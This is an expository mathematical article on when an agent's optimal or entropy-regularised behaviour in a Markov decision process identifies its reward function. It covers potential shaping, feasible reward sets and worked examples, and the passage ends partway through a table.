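# When optimal behaviour determines the reward in a Markov decision process, and how the transitions decide it

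## What does it mean for behaviour to determine a reward?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Economists have used such models for workers choosing between job offers, and engineers have used them for robots. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, assumes that it is doing well by some reward function, and tries to work out which one.

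Many reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. How much these rewards differ depends on the kind of agent and, to a large degree, on which states of the world can follow which.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Its transition structure gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the agent lands in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

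A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour, the probability that it takes action $a$ when it is in state $s$. The value function of a policy is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big] \quad \text{with } s_0 = s,$$

the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it keeps to the policy. The Q-function splits off the first step:

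$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

This is the total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible behaviour, marked with a star, the two functions meet in the Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a Q^{*}(s,a) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right].$$

The value of a state is the value of its best action, which is that action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. This equation has exactly one solution, even though $V^*$ appears on both sides. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for $V^*$ multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeating the process converges to the same solution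 from any starting guess. The difference $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's optimality gap, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

An observer who sees the agent prefer one action to another learns something about two values of $Q$, but each value is the sum of an immediate reward and expected later rewards. The preference alone doesn't show which part explains it. For example, someone who walks into the kitchen may like being there, or may only be passing through to the garden. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating these two parts as the fundamental challenge of the field.

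### What the reward can depend on

The reward $R(s,a)$ is a state-action reward. A state-only reward $R(s)$ depends only on the agent's current state. A transition reward $R(s,a,s')$ also depends on the next state, so it can penalise a robot for falling on the ice as well as for stepping onto it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the observer has to find $n$ unknown numbers for a state-only reward, $nk$ for a state-action reward and $n^2k$ for a transition reward.

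More unknowns leave more room for ambiguity, some of it by construction. An agent does not know where an action will take it until it has acted, so only the average reward over the possible outcomes, $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) R(s,a,s')$, affects its choice. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes then affect the agent's choice exactly as rewards of 5 and 5 would. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this kind of change S'-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and point out that it also lets the reward of an impossible transition take any value. We cannot distinguish such rewards by observing the agent in that one environment, however long we watch.

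An observer who assumes a state-action reward avoids this problem only because the assumption already averages the reward over outcomes. Assuming a state-only reward is more restrictive, since every action in a state must then have the same reward, which rules out many alternatives that would otherwise fit. The observer recovers more if the agent's reward does depend only on the state, but otherwise may infer a wrong reward or find that none fits.

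Researchers have not agreed on which kind of reward function to use. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell (2000), who formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used state-only rewards, while Cao and colleagues used state-action rewards. Skalse and Abate themselves use transition rewards. Two theorems about recovering "the reward" may therefore cover different kinds of reward, so it is worth checking which kind each covers before comparing them.

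### Two kinds of demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer must assume how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Researchers call this assumption a behavioural model, and two such models matter most here.

An exactly optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest long-run value, those with an optimality gap of zero. For most rewards, each state has only one such action, so the agent does the same thing every time it reaches that state. Its behaviour is therefore imprecise evidence about the reward, which can often change a good deal without affecting what the agent does, until a tiny further change makes a different action optimal. A reward that is the same everywhere is a degenerate explanation that always fits, because it makes every action optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour.

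An entropy-regularised demonstrator collects a bonus for randomness on top of its reward. The measure of randomness is the entropy $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, $\log k$, when the agent picks evenly among $k$ actions. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)\right],$$

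where $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then has what machine learners call the softmax form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_\lambda(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

Here $Q_\lambda(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V_\lambda(s')$, as before, but $V_\lambda(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda)$ is a smoothed maximum that replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. Every action has positive probability, and better actions have higher probability. The agent's behaviour approaches exact optimality as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, and approaches a uniform choice among actions as $\lambda$ grows.

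Rawat and Rust, who come to the subject from economics, see no clear reason why people should value randomness for its own sake. Economists read the same formula differently. They treat the agent as exactly optimal, but assume that each action also carries a small payoff that varies at random from step to step and that only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, and $\lambda$ equals 1, the two accounts give the same Q-function, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell them apart, so the entropy-regularised demonstrator can represent a person whose preferences vary from moment to moment as well as a program that explores on purpose.

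Neither model describes people realistically. For instance, Skalse and Abate point to a large body of evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, which a fixed factor $\gamma$ per step cannot reproduce.

### What "identifiable" means

Suppose the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition structure, the discount factor and the kind of demonstrator, including the value of $\lambda$ if the demonstrator is entropy-regularised. Suppose the observer also knows the policy exactly, as if after watching forever. The reward is identifiable if only one reward function of the kind under consideration produces that policy.

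Strictly speaking, behaviour does not determine a reward unless the observer already knows something about the reward's size. Adding the same number $c$ to every reward raises every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so no comparison between actions changes. This ambiguity matters little, and theorists usually ask only that the reward be identified up to a constant, which means that any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ only by the same number added everywhere.

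If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. Doubling all rewards doubles all values and does not change the best action, so an observer could at best recover the reward up to a constant and a positive scale. The entropy-regularised demonstrator does change its behaviour when rewards double, because its bonus for randomness stays the same and so matters less relative to the rewards.

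Skalse and colleagues define the general case by saying that data determine the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards yield the same data exactly when one of those transformations turns the first reward into the second. The larger the set, the less the observer knows about the reward. Potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. It gives a much larger set than adding constants and multiplying by positive numbers, because the potential can be almost any function of the state.

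None of this has to do with running out of data. Someone who has watched an agent for an afternoon has a statistical problem as well, but a longer watch will cure that one. Cao and colleagues describe the simplest cure, which is to count. Among all visits to a state, the share in which the agent took a given action converges to the probability that its policy gives to that action, and the same kind of counting yields the transition probabilities. An entropy-regularised agent that can get from any state to any other will in time try every action everywhere, so both estimates become as good as one likes. (An exactly optimal agent leaves some actions untried, and the observer has to learn where those lead in some other way.)

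The ambiguity about the reward remains even without sampling error, just as knowing the exact sum of two numbers does not determine the numbers. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for a fully known policy and a third for a finite set of observed trajectories. In every case, they found that many rewards fit the behaviour, which they called degeneracy.

### Two processes small enough to work by hand

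The two-state process has states A and B and two actions. "Stay" always leaves the agent where it is, and "switch" always takes it to the other state. A state-action reward for this process consists of four numbers, and a state-only reward consists of two.

Suppose the agent receives 1 for each step it begins in B and 0 for each step it begins in A, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The exactly optimal demonstrator switches out of A and then stays in B. State B is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and state A is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying in A for one step before switching would be worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, an optimality gap of 0.9. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with the same reward and $\lambda = 1$ switches out of A only about 71% of the time and stays in B about 71% of the time. If the reward for B doubles to 2, the optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change, but the entropy-regularised demonstrator's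 probabilities both rise to about 86%.

The four-cell grid is a two-by-two square in which the agent must move horizontally or vertically to an adjacent cell at every step. It has four states with two actions in each, so a state-action reward has eight numbers and a state-only reward has four. In both the grid and the two-state process, every action has a deterministic outcome and the agent can get from any state to any other. Apart from size, they differ in that the agent can stay in a state indefinitely in the two-state process but cannot stay in a cell of the grid.

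### Where the question came from, and why the policy is not enough

The inverse question is older than machine learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy, and found ways to solve some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) looked for all the quadratic losses that make a given control law optimal for a linear system.

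Economists came to the problem through estimating dynamic discrete choice models, their name for decision processes with private payoffs. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust conceded that few people were likely to care about Zurcher or his engines, but he used the case as a simple setting in which to show how to estimate such a model.

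In machine learning, Cao and colleagues credit Russell (1998) with observing, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, that the problem has no unique answer. Ng and Russell then described all the rewards that fit a given policy and proposed ways to choose one. According to Kang, the two fields used almost the same probabilistic model for decades but described it in completely different vocabularies.

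Sometimes knowing the policy is enough, and there is no need to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate observe that when the aim is only to imitate, the inferred preferences need not be the agent's real ones as long as they help to reproduce the behaviour. But a policy specifies only what to do in each state, and the agent arrived at it under one particular transition structure. If the city closes a bridge, the turns a driver used to take don't show which detour the driver will choose. An observer who knows the driver's reward can work out the detour by solving the Bellman equation with the new transitions. Economists know the general point as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy does, so a model built on the old rules gives wrong predictions when the policy changes.

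Rawat and Rust give a case from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has hardly varied, so past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast depends on the inferred preferences being correct, and a perfect fit to behaviour under the old tax does not guarantee that they are.

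## Which rewards make a given policy optimal?

Suppose an observer has watched an exactly optimal demonstrator and knows which action it takes in every state. The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which that behaviour is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes this set by linear inequalities in the reward, given the transition structure, the discount factor and the policy.

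### Ng and Russell's inequalities

With the states in a fixed order, the reward is a column vector $R$ with one entry per state. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ contains the probabilities of the next states after taking $a$ in $s$. The row for $s$ in the matrix $P_{\text{best}}$ is the row for $s$ in $P_a$, where $a$ is the action the agent takes in $s$. If the agent in the two-state process goes to B and stays there, $P_{\text{best}}$ has the "switch" row for A and the "stay" row for B.

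The value of the observed policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{\text{best}} V$, and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of visits that the agent can expect to make to $s'$ if it starts in $s$.

The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. In symbols, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

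$$R(s) + \gamma (P_{\text{best}} V)(s) \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma (P_a V)(s).$$

Longer departures need no separate check. If the inequality holds everywhere, $V$ solves the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function.

The agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does next, so this term cancels. Dividing by $\gamma$ and putting in the formula for $V$ leaves

$$(P_{\text{best}} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\text{best}})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{in every entry, for every action } a.$$

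If $\gamma$ is zero, we cannot divide by it, but then the agent ignores the future and every policy is optimal for a state-only reward. Each entry is the expected value of the next state under the agent's action minus the expected value under the alternative. Multiplying this difference by $\gamma$ gives the alternative's optimality gap. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ comparisons, since comparing the agent's action with itself gives only $0 \ge 0$.

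The inequalities are linear in $R$ and have zero on the right-hand side. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum, and so does either reward multiplied by any non-negative number. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the feasible set is the intersection of these half-spaces. It always contains the origin, which is the zero reward.

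Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method that always recognised the zero reward would have to misjudge some agents with nonzero rewards, because an agent with zero reward can behave exactly like one of them. They therefore require a method to succeed only on nonzero rewards. Excluding the zero reward doesn't help much in a single environment, though, because the cone also contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero. The inequalities alone can't choose among the rewards that fit, so Ng and Russell added a rule for doing so.

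### What the inequalities give in small cases

For the agent that goes to B and stays there, the value of B is $R(B)/(1-\gamma)$ and the value of A is $R(A) + \gamma R(B)/(1-\gamma)$. There are two alternatives to check. Staying in A would forgo the move to B, and switching out of B would take the agent back to A. Both comparisons come down to $V(B) - V(A) \ge 0$, and

$$V(B) - V(A) = R(B) - R(A).$$

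The policy is therefore optimal exactly when $R(B) \ge R(A)$, and this condition does not depend on the discount factor. The observer learns only this inequality between the two unknown rewards, and cannot tell from the behaviour whether the agent prefers B slightly or strongly.

The other policies in this process show how restrictive a state-only reward is. An agent that goes to A and stays there must have $R(A) \ge R(B)$. An agent that stays wherever it is must have both $R(A) \ge R(B)$ and $R(B) \ge R(A)$, so the two rewards must be equal. The same holds for an agent that always switches. An observer who assumes state-only rewards must therefore conclude that both of these agents are indifferent between A and B, although the agent that stays may dislike moving.

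The inequalities constrain the reward less in the four-cell grid. Number the cells 1 to 4 clockwise and suppose the agent goes to cell 2 whenever it can and otherwise to cell 1. Cells 2 and 4 both lead to cell 1, so their values differ only by the difference in their own rewards. The same is true of cells 1 and 3, which both lead to cell 2. The behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when $R(2) \ge R(4)$ and $R(1) \ge R(3)$. Neither condition compares neighbouring cells, so the observer can't tell whether the agent prefers cell 1 or cell 2, even though it ends up alternating between them forever.

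### Changes that work in every environment

A hidden reward change alters the reward without changing the observed behaviour. Some changes are hidden in any environment, while others require the environment to have certain properties.

Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number preserves the optimal policies for every choice of actions, transitions and discount factor. Amin and Singh prove that, for state-only rewards, no other changes do this. They regard the constant and scale as a matter of units, so they subtract the lowest reward, divide by the range, and treat two rewards with the same result as one. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

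Changing the rewards can change the optimal policy even if their order stays the same, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Suppose that staying in A earns 1 per step, staying in B earns 2 and switching earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in A can collect 10 by staying there forever or 18 by moving to B, so it moves. If the reward for staying in A rises to 1.9, the order of the rewards is unchanged, but staying is now worth 19, so the agent stays. Because the agent adds up rewards over time, its best actions depend on the rewards' relative sizes, though an observer who sees only those actions learns little about the sizes.

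### Potential shaping

Transition rewards allow a much larger family of hidden changes. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the argument. Follow the agent along any trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ for $T$ steps and add up the discounted shaping terms:

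$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, because a function on finitely many states is bounded. Shaping therefore lowers the total reward of every trajectory by $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of its starting state. The agent has no control over that state, so the ranking of its options doesn't change. $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so every optimality gap stays the same.

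In the two-state process, the earlier reward was 1 for each step that begins in B, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If A has a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10, the new reward is 9 for moving from A to B, −9 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in either state. Although the first reward suggests an agent that enjoys being in B and the second suggests one that enjoys arriving there, both lead to the same behaviour and the same gap of 0.9 for each inferior action.

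The penalty for leaving B keeps the agent from shuttling between the states forever. Without it, an agent that earned an extra 9 for each arrival in B would, starting from A, get about 52 by shuttling, against 18 by going to B once and staying. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shaping rewards around a cycle need not sum to zero, since they can all be positive. For instance, a constant potential of $-10$ adds 1 to every step when $\gamma = 0.9$. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is a special case of shaping, with the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

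The telescoping proof applies to each trajectory separately, so it holds whatever the transition probabilities are. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* restates: a change to transition rewards that preserves optimal policies for every choice of transitions and original reward must be potential shaping, apart from a constant and a positive scale. This is consistent with Amin and Singh's theorem for state-only rewards, which allows only constants and scaling. A shaping term depends on the next state unless its potential is constant, so a state-only reward can't include one with a non-constant potential.

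The guarantee that holds "whichever trajectories are possible" covers only rewards that still depend on the state the agent actually reaches. An observer who works with state-action rewards replaces $\gamma\Phi(s')$ with its average over next states. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so the guarantee may not hold if they change.

Suppose that the switch in A breaks, so that using it leaves the agent in A. Under the shaped transition reward, the agent earns 9 only if it arrives in B, so it gets nothing from using the broken switch. An agent that starts in B stays there, as it would under the original reward. But suppose the observer has written the shaped reward as a state-action reward, with 9 for using the switch in A. An agent with that reward would use the broken switch forever and collect 90. If it started in B, it would even accept the loss of 9 to get to A, because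 leaving would be worth 72, including that loss, and staying would be worth nothing.

Tasks that end need one more condition. If an episode stops at a terminal state, the potential there remains in the return and might influence which ending the agent chooses. A standard remedy is to set $\Phi$ to zero at every terminal state. Adding a constant to the reward can then also change which policy is optimal. If each step before the end earns an extra 1 and no reward follows the end, the agent has a new reason to put off finishing.

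### Redistribution over next states

Unlike shaping, redistributing reward over an action's possible outcomes requires knowing the transition probabilities, because it must preserve an average that depends on them. The earlier rewards of 0 and 10 have the same average as 5 and 5 only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the second outcome becomes nine times as likely as the first, the averages are 9 and 5.

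Skalse and colleagues prove that knowing the whole Q-function would not remove this ambiguity. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the expected reward of each action as $Q(s,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The Q-function therefore determines the expected reward of each action, but not how that reward is divided among outcomes.

When each action in a state can lead to only one next state, there is no reward to divide among several next states, but the rewards for impossible transitions can still take any value. In the two-state process, 4 of the 8 combinations of state, action and next state are possible. In the grid, 8 of the 32 are possible, so the other 24 entries of a transition reward are arbitrary.

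### Every reward that fits

For a known environment, Skalse and colleagues give the complete answer. They call a change from one reward to another optimality-preserving if some function $\Psi$ on the states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for the new reward $R$, with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old one. They prove that the optimal actions determine the reward up to changes of this kind and no further. Written for state-action rewards, the result is a formula for every reward that fits:

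$$R(s,a) = \Psi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Psi(s') - g(s,a),$$

where $g(s,a)$ is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others.

If a reward makes the policy optimal, let $\Psi$ be its optimal value function and $g$ its optimality gaps. The formula is then the Bellman equation rearranged. Conversely, take any $\Psi$ and any nonnegative $g$ with zeros in the required places. Rearranging the formula gives $R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Psi(s') = \Psi(s) - g(s,a)$. The maximum of the right-hand side over actions is $\Psi(s)$, because no gap is negative and at least one in each state is zero. So $\Psi$ solves the Bellman equation and must be the optimal value function of this reward, and the optimal actions are those with zero gap.

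Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues had derived the same two-part form in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), for an observer who sees a single policy. The part with $\Psi$ is potential shaping, averaged over next states, with the potential $-\Psi$. It depends on the environment but not on the agent's behaviour, which alone determines where $g$ is zero. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a version for tasks of fixed length, with a separate value function and separate gaps for each step.

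The three rewards below all make it optimal to go to B and stay there, again with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| What the agent earns | $\Psi(A)$ | $\Psi(B)$ | Gap, stay in A | Gap, switch from B | $R$(A, stay) | $R$(A, switch) | $R$(B, stay) | $R$(B, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step begun in B | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 for moving to B, −9 for leaving it | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
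| −1 for each departure from the policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first two rows have the same gaps and differ by shaping. The third changes the gaps as well. It gives zero for whatever the agent does and minus one for anything else, and a reward built this way can explain any policy in any environment. An agent that always stays where it is, which a state-only observer had to call indifferent, may instead be penalised for moving. But with state-action rewards the observer can no longer conclude that B is at least as good as A, which was the only conclusion the state-only assumption gave. In the second row, starting in B has value 0 and starting in A has value 9.

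Shaping by $\Phi$ replaces $\Psi$ with $\Psi - \Phi$ and leaves the gaps unchanged. Scaling the reward by a positive constant multiplies both $\Psi$ and the gaps by that constant. An observer of exactly optimal behaviour cannot detect either change, nor can they detect changes in the sizes of the positive gaps. Each action's positive gap can change independently, provided it stays positive.

The observer can't see $\Psi$ because the agent never reports how good it is to be in a state. It only chooses among the actions available there, and raising $\Psi$ in one state raises the Q-values of all those actions equally. The agent in A does choose between ending up in A and ending up in B, but immediate rewards can offset any difference between the two. The gaps stay hidden because an exactly optimal agent avoids an inferior action just as completely when it would lose a thousandth as when it would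 lose a thousand. (An entropy-regularised agent does take inferior actions, and the logarithms of its probabilities tell the observer how large the gaps are.)

Observing the optimal behaviour does not reduce the number of unknowns in a state-action reward. If each state has one optimal action, there are $n$ values of $\Psi$ and $n(k-1)$ positive gaps, which makes $nk$ numbers, as many as the reward had to begin with. The behaviour fixes the sign of each gap but not its size. A state-only reward has less freedom because each state has just one reward. The gaps must then equal $\gamma(P_{\text{best}} - P_a)\Psi$, so $\Psi$ determines them, and requiring them to be non-negative recovers Ng and Russell's inequalities.

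One way to learn about the gaps is to watch a worse agent too, if the observer knows an upper limit on how much long-run value that agent loses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can observe its test drivers and juniors as well as its professionals. In the two-state process, an agent that never leaves A loses the gap of staying there at every step, which adds up to $g(A,\text{stay})/(1-\gamma)$. If the observer knows that this loss is at most 9, the gap can be at most 0.9. The gap for switching out of B remains unlimited, because the worse agent never does that, and $\Psi$ remains free. The worse agent therefore helps most when it behaves very differently from the best one but does almost as well, and the observer has to know how well it does from some other source.

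### Seeing one best action or all of them

The formula with strictly positive gaps assumes that the observer knows every optimal action in every state. An agent that picks at random among equally good actions would eventually reveal them all. An observer who has seen only one policy knows that the actions the agent took have zero gaps, but not whether the other gaps are positive or zero. Metelli and colleagues therefore require only $g(s,a) \ge 0$ for actions that the agent didn't take. If all these gaps are strictly positive, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

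Knowing all the optimal actions rules out rewards under which any other action ties with the best. It rules out the zero reward, for example, unless the agent is indifferent everywhere. This mostly removes the boundary of the cone. The gap in value between optimal and other actions must be positive but can be arbitrarily small, so the observer is no closer to knowing any magnitude.

Real ties are more informative, because each one gives the observer an equation instead of an inequality. Suppose the agent in the grid earns 1 for each step that begins in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere. From cell 1 it can reach cell 3 through cell 2 or cell 4, and both routes are equally good. If the agent always goes through cell 2, an observer who assumes a state-only reward learns that $R(2) \ge R(4)$. If the agent sometimes takes each route and the observer assumes it is exactly optimal, the observer learns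 that $R(2) = R(4)$.

With state-action rewards, the agent has ties in cells 1 and 3, and the two equations reduce eight free numbers to six. But ties are rare, as Cao and colleagues note, and when a reward has none, one optimal policy shows every optimal action. The observer still can't be sure from the behaviour that there are no ties, because an agent that always breaks a tie the same way looks like one with a strict preference.

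## How much more does a randomising demonstrator reveal?

An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals neither the state values nor the sizes of the optimality gaps. With an entropy-regularised demonstrator, the probability of each action depends on the size of its gap, so an observer who knows the weight $\lambda$ of the entropy bonus can compute the gaps, but not the state values, from the action probabilities.

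In the two-state process with a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B, the entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ left A about 71% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds of leaving (0.711 to 0.289) is 0.9, which is the gap for staying in A.

### The rewards that fit the probabilities

The denominator of the softmax formula equals $\exp(V_\lambda(s)/\lambda)$, so $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q_\lambda(s,a) - V_\lambda(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms gives

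$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q_\lambda(s,a) - V_\lambda(s).$$

The observer knows the left-hand side. Replacing $Q_\lambda$ by its definition and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V_\lambda(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\lambda(s').$$

Every reward that produces the observed policy must have this form, with its own value function in the place of $V_\lambda$. The observer doesn't know that value function. The first theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the behaviour does not restrict it at all. Choose any function $v$ of the state, and the reward

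$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function. The only condition is that every action has positive probability, since otherwise the logarithm is infinite.

To prove this, insert the reward into the smoothed Bellman equation and try $v$ as the solution. The terms in $v(s')$ cancel, leaving

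$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \exp\big(v(s)/\lambda\big) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is a solution, and it remains to rule out any other. Let $V_\lambda$ be the reward's value function and let $d(s) = (V_\lambda(s) - v(s))/\lambda$. The Bellman equation then becomes

$$\exp(d(s)) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s')\Big).$$

If $M$ is the largest value of $d$, no exponent on the right exceeds $\gamma M$. In the state where $d$ equals $M$, this gives $M \le \gamma M$, so $M$ can't be positive. The same argument shows that the smallest value of $d$ can't be negative. So $d$ is zero everywhere, $V_\lambda$ equals $v$, and the softmax formula returns $\pi$.

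The formula is close to the one for the exactly optimal agent, $R = \Psi - \gamma \sum P\,\Psi - g$. The free function $v$ replaces $\Psi$, and $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ replaces the gap $g(s,a)$. The observer can now compute this second term for every action. It is positive even for the best action, because the smoothed maximum $V_\lambda$ is larger than every $Q_\lambda$. An action's gap from the best one is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the best action's probability to its own.

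Moving the logarithm to the other side gives $Q_\lambda(s,a) - \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = V_\lambda(s)$, so the left side has the same value for every action in a state. The observer therefore gets an equation for every action, whereas an exactly optimal agent gives only an inequality for each action it avoids.

Subtracting two rewards that fit the same policy cancels the logarithms and leaves only terms in $v$. Two rewards therefore produce the same policy exactly when they differ by a potential-shaping term averaged over next states.

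### Counting what is left

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a state-action reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in all. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one value of $v$ for each state. Cao and colleagues offer this count as an intuitive check on their theorem.

The count is the same whatever the transitions. If two functions $v$ gave the same reward, their difference $w$ would satisfy $w(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s')$ for every state and action. In the state where $w$ is furthest from zero, its size would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $w$ must be zero. Different choices of $v$ always give different rewards. The transitions determine which rewards belong to the set, but not how many dimensions it has. (If the observer assumes a state-only reward,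 the transitions do affect the number of dimensions.)

The behaviour leaves two free numbers in the two-state process and four in the grid. In each case, one free direction is the harmless constant. A process with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 unknowns, of which only 100 remain free. Even so, the observer may not know a single reward for certain, because changing $v$ in one state changes the reward of every action there and of every action elsewhere that might lead there.

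The count also assumes exact probabilities, and these become hard to estimate as $\lambda$ shrinks. In the example with a gap of 0.9, the agent stays in A about once in 8,100 visits when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and about once in 66 million when $\lambda$ is 0.05. In theory the observer can recover the gap for any positive $\lambda$, but with a realistic amount of data, an agent with very little noise looks exactly optimal.

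### One policy, three explanations

Suppose the observed agent in the two-state process stays in A with probability 0.25 and in B with probability 0.5. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The log probabilities are −1.386 for staying in A, −0.288 for leaving A, and −0.693 for each action in B. Each row below starts from a different choice of $v$.

| $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $R$(A, stay) | $R$(A, switch) | $R$(B, stay) | $R$(B, switch) |
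|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.286 | 0.712 | −0.693 | −1.593 |
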